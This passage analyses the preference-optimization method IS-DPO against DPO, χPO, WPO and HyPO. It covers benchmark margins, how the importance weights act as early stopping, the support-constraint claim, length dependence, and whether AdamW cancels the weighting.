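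IS-DPO leads everywhere except on AlpacaEval, where χPO scores higher. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, IS-DPO beats DPO by half a percentage point and trails χPO by the same margin, which is about four prompts. Its lead in dialogue is larger, at about three points, but the GPT-4 comparison used only 256 prompts, so the sampling error alone is nearly three points.

The two datasets violate the proof's assumption to different degrees. For dialogue, the reference policy was first trained on the dataset's chosen answers, which brings it closer to the data. The models tested on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench were trained on UltraFeedback, whose answers came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. If the denominator matters, we would expect a clearer gain on dialogue, but the differences are too small to settle whether it does.

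### Training that stops itself

During training, the average ratio π_θ/π_ref on the training answers falls, and the pair weights fall with it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this acts as early stopping, because fewer pairs keep a noticeable weight and the policy stops changing before it gets worse. In the summary experiment, the policy settled at a KL divergence of about 30 without anyone checking a held-out set.

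Nguyen and colleagues also describe the weight as a support constraint. If the policy shifts towards answers that the reference never gives, importance sampling omits those answers, which biases the estimate. They consider this bias useful because it prevents training updates based on guesses about unseen answers.

The comparison with a support constraint is loose. As Ackermann and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so nothing is outside the reference's support. A real support constraint would also bar the policy from moving to unsupported answers, whereas IS-DPO only reduces further training once it has moved. In the example by Song and colleagues, DPO with β = 0.01 shifted 63% of the probability to an answer missing from the data. If the two answers in the data are equally good, each keeps 37% of its reference probability, and the pair's weight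 is 0.37² = 0.14. This weight cuts training on that pair to about a seventh of its former strength, but IS-DPO does nothing to move the 63% back, whereas HyPO's KL penalty on fresh answers would.

The stopping point also depends on length, because IS-DPO doesn't average over tokens as WPO does. A pair's weight drops to a hundredth when R_w + R_l reaches −4.6. That takes an average fall of 4.5% in each token's probability for two 50-token summaries, but only 0.8% for two 300-token answers. A setting that stops training at the right time for summaries may therefore stop it far too early for long answers.

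### Useful stopping or lost signal?

A low weight doesn't show whether stopping is a good idea. In the other example by Song and colleagues, the best answer was missing from the data, and DPO correctly moved probability towards it. The two answers in the data fell from a third each to 9% and 24%, which gives their pair a weight of 0.20, close to the 0.14 in the harmful case.

The average ratio is still informative about coverage. Like any importance ratio, this ratio should average 1 over answers sampled from the policy in its denominator, here the reference. If the data came from the reference and the measured average is far below 1, the policy has moved much of its probability to answers that the sample does not represent. Finding out whether those answers are better requires generating some and having a judge compare them with the reference's. In the summary experiment, the reward model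 was the judge, and stopping was probably the right choice because most rivals declined after their peak. A developer without such a judge would need to arrange the evaluation that automatic stopping was supposed to make unnecessary.

It also helps to look at the individual pairs that have lost their weight. With β = 0.1, two pairs could look like this:

| | R_w | R_l | Pair weight | Gradient factor in plain DPO |
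|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair already learned | −1 | −6 | 0.0009 | 0.38 |
| Pair getting worse | −4 | −3 | 0.0009 | 0.52 |

The two pairs have equal weights because their sums are equal. The low weight on the first pair loses little useful evidence, since the chosen answer has already become much more likely relative to the rejected one. On the second pair, training has moved the policy in the wrong direction, and the low weight keeps the label from correcting it. If many low-weight pairs resemble the second one, IS-DPO is discarding useful evidence. WPO can do this too, but it discards much less because it uses a geometric mean.

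IS-DPO's benefit may come from weighting some pairs more than others, or just from slowing training down. Nguyen and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If all the weights shrank slowly by the same factor, AdamW would largely cancel the effect, so the weights probably stop training only when they fall quickly or unequally. The learning rate also fell towards the end of training, which would slow any method. With β = 0.1, however, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than its rivals and still scored higher, so it does more than hold the policy back. A direct test would replace each pair's weight with the average weight of its batch. If the model did just as well, the individual ratios would not matter, and neither would the choice of denominator within a batch. None of the paper's baselines does this.
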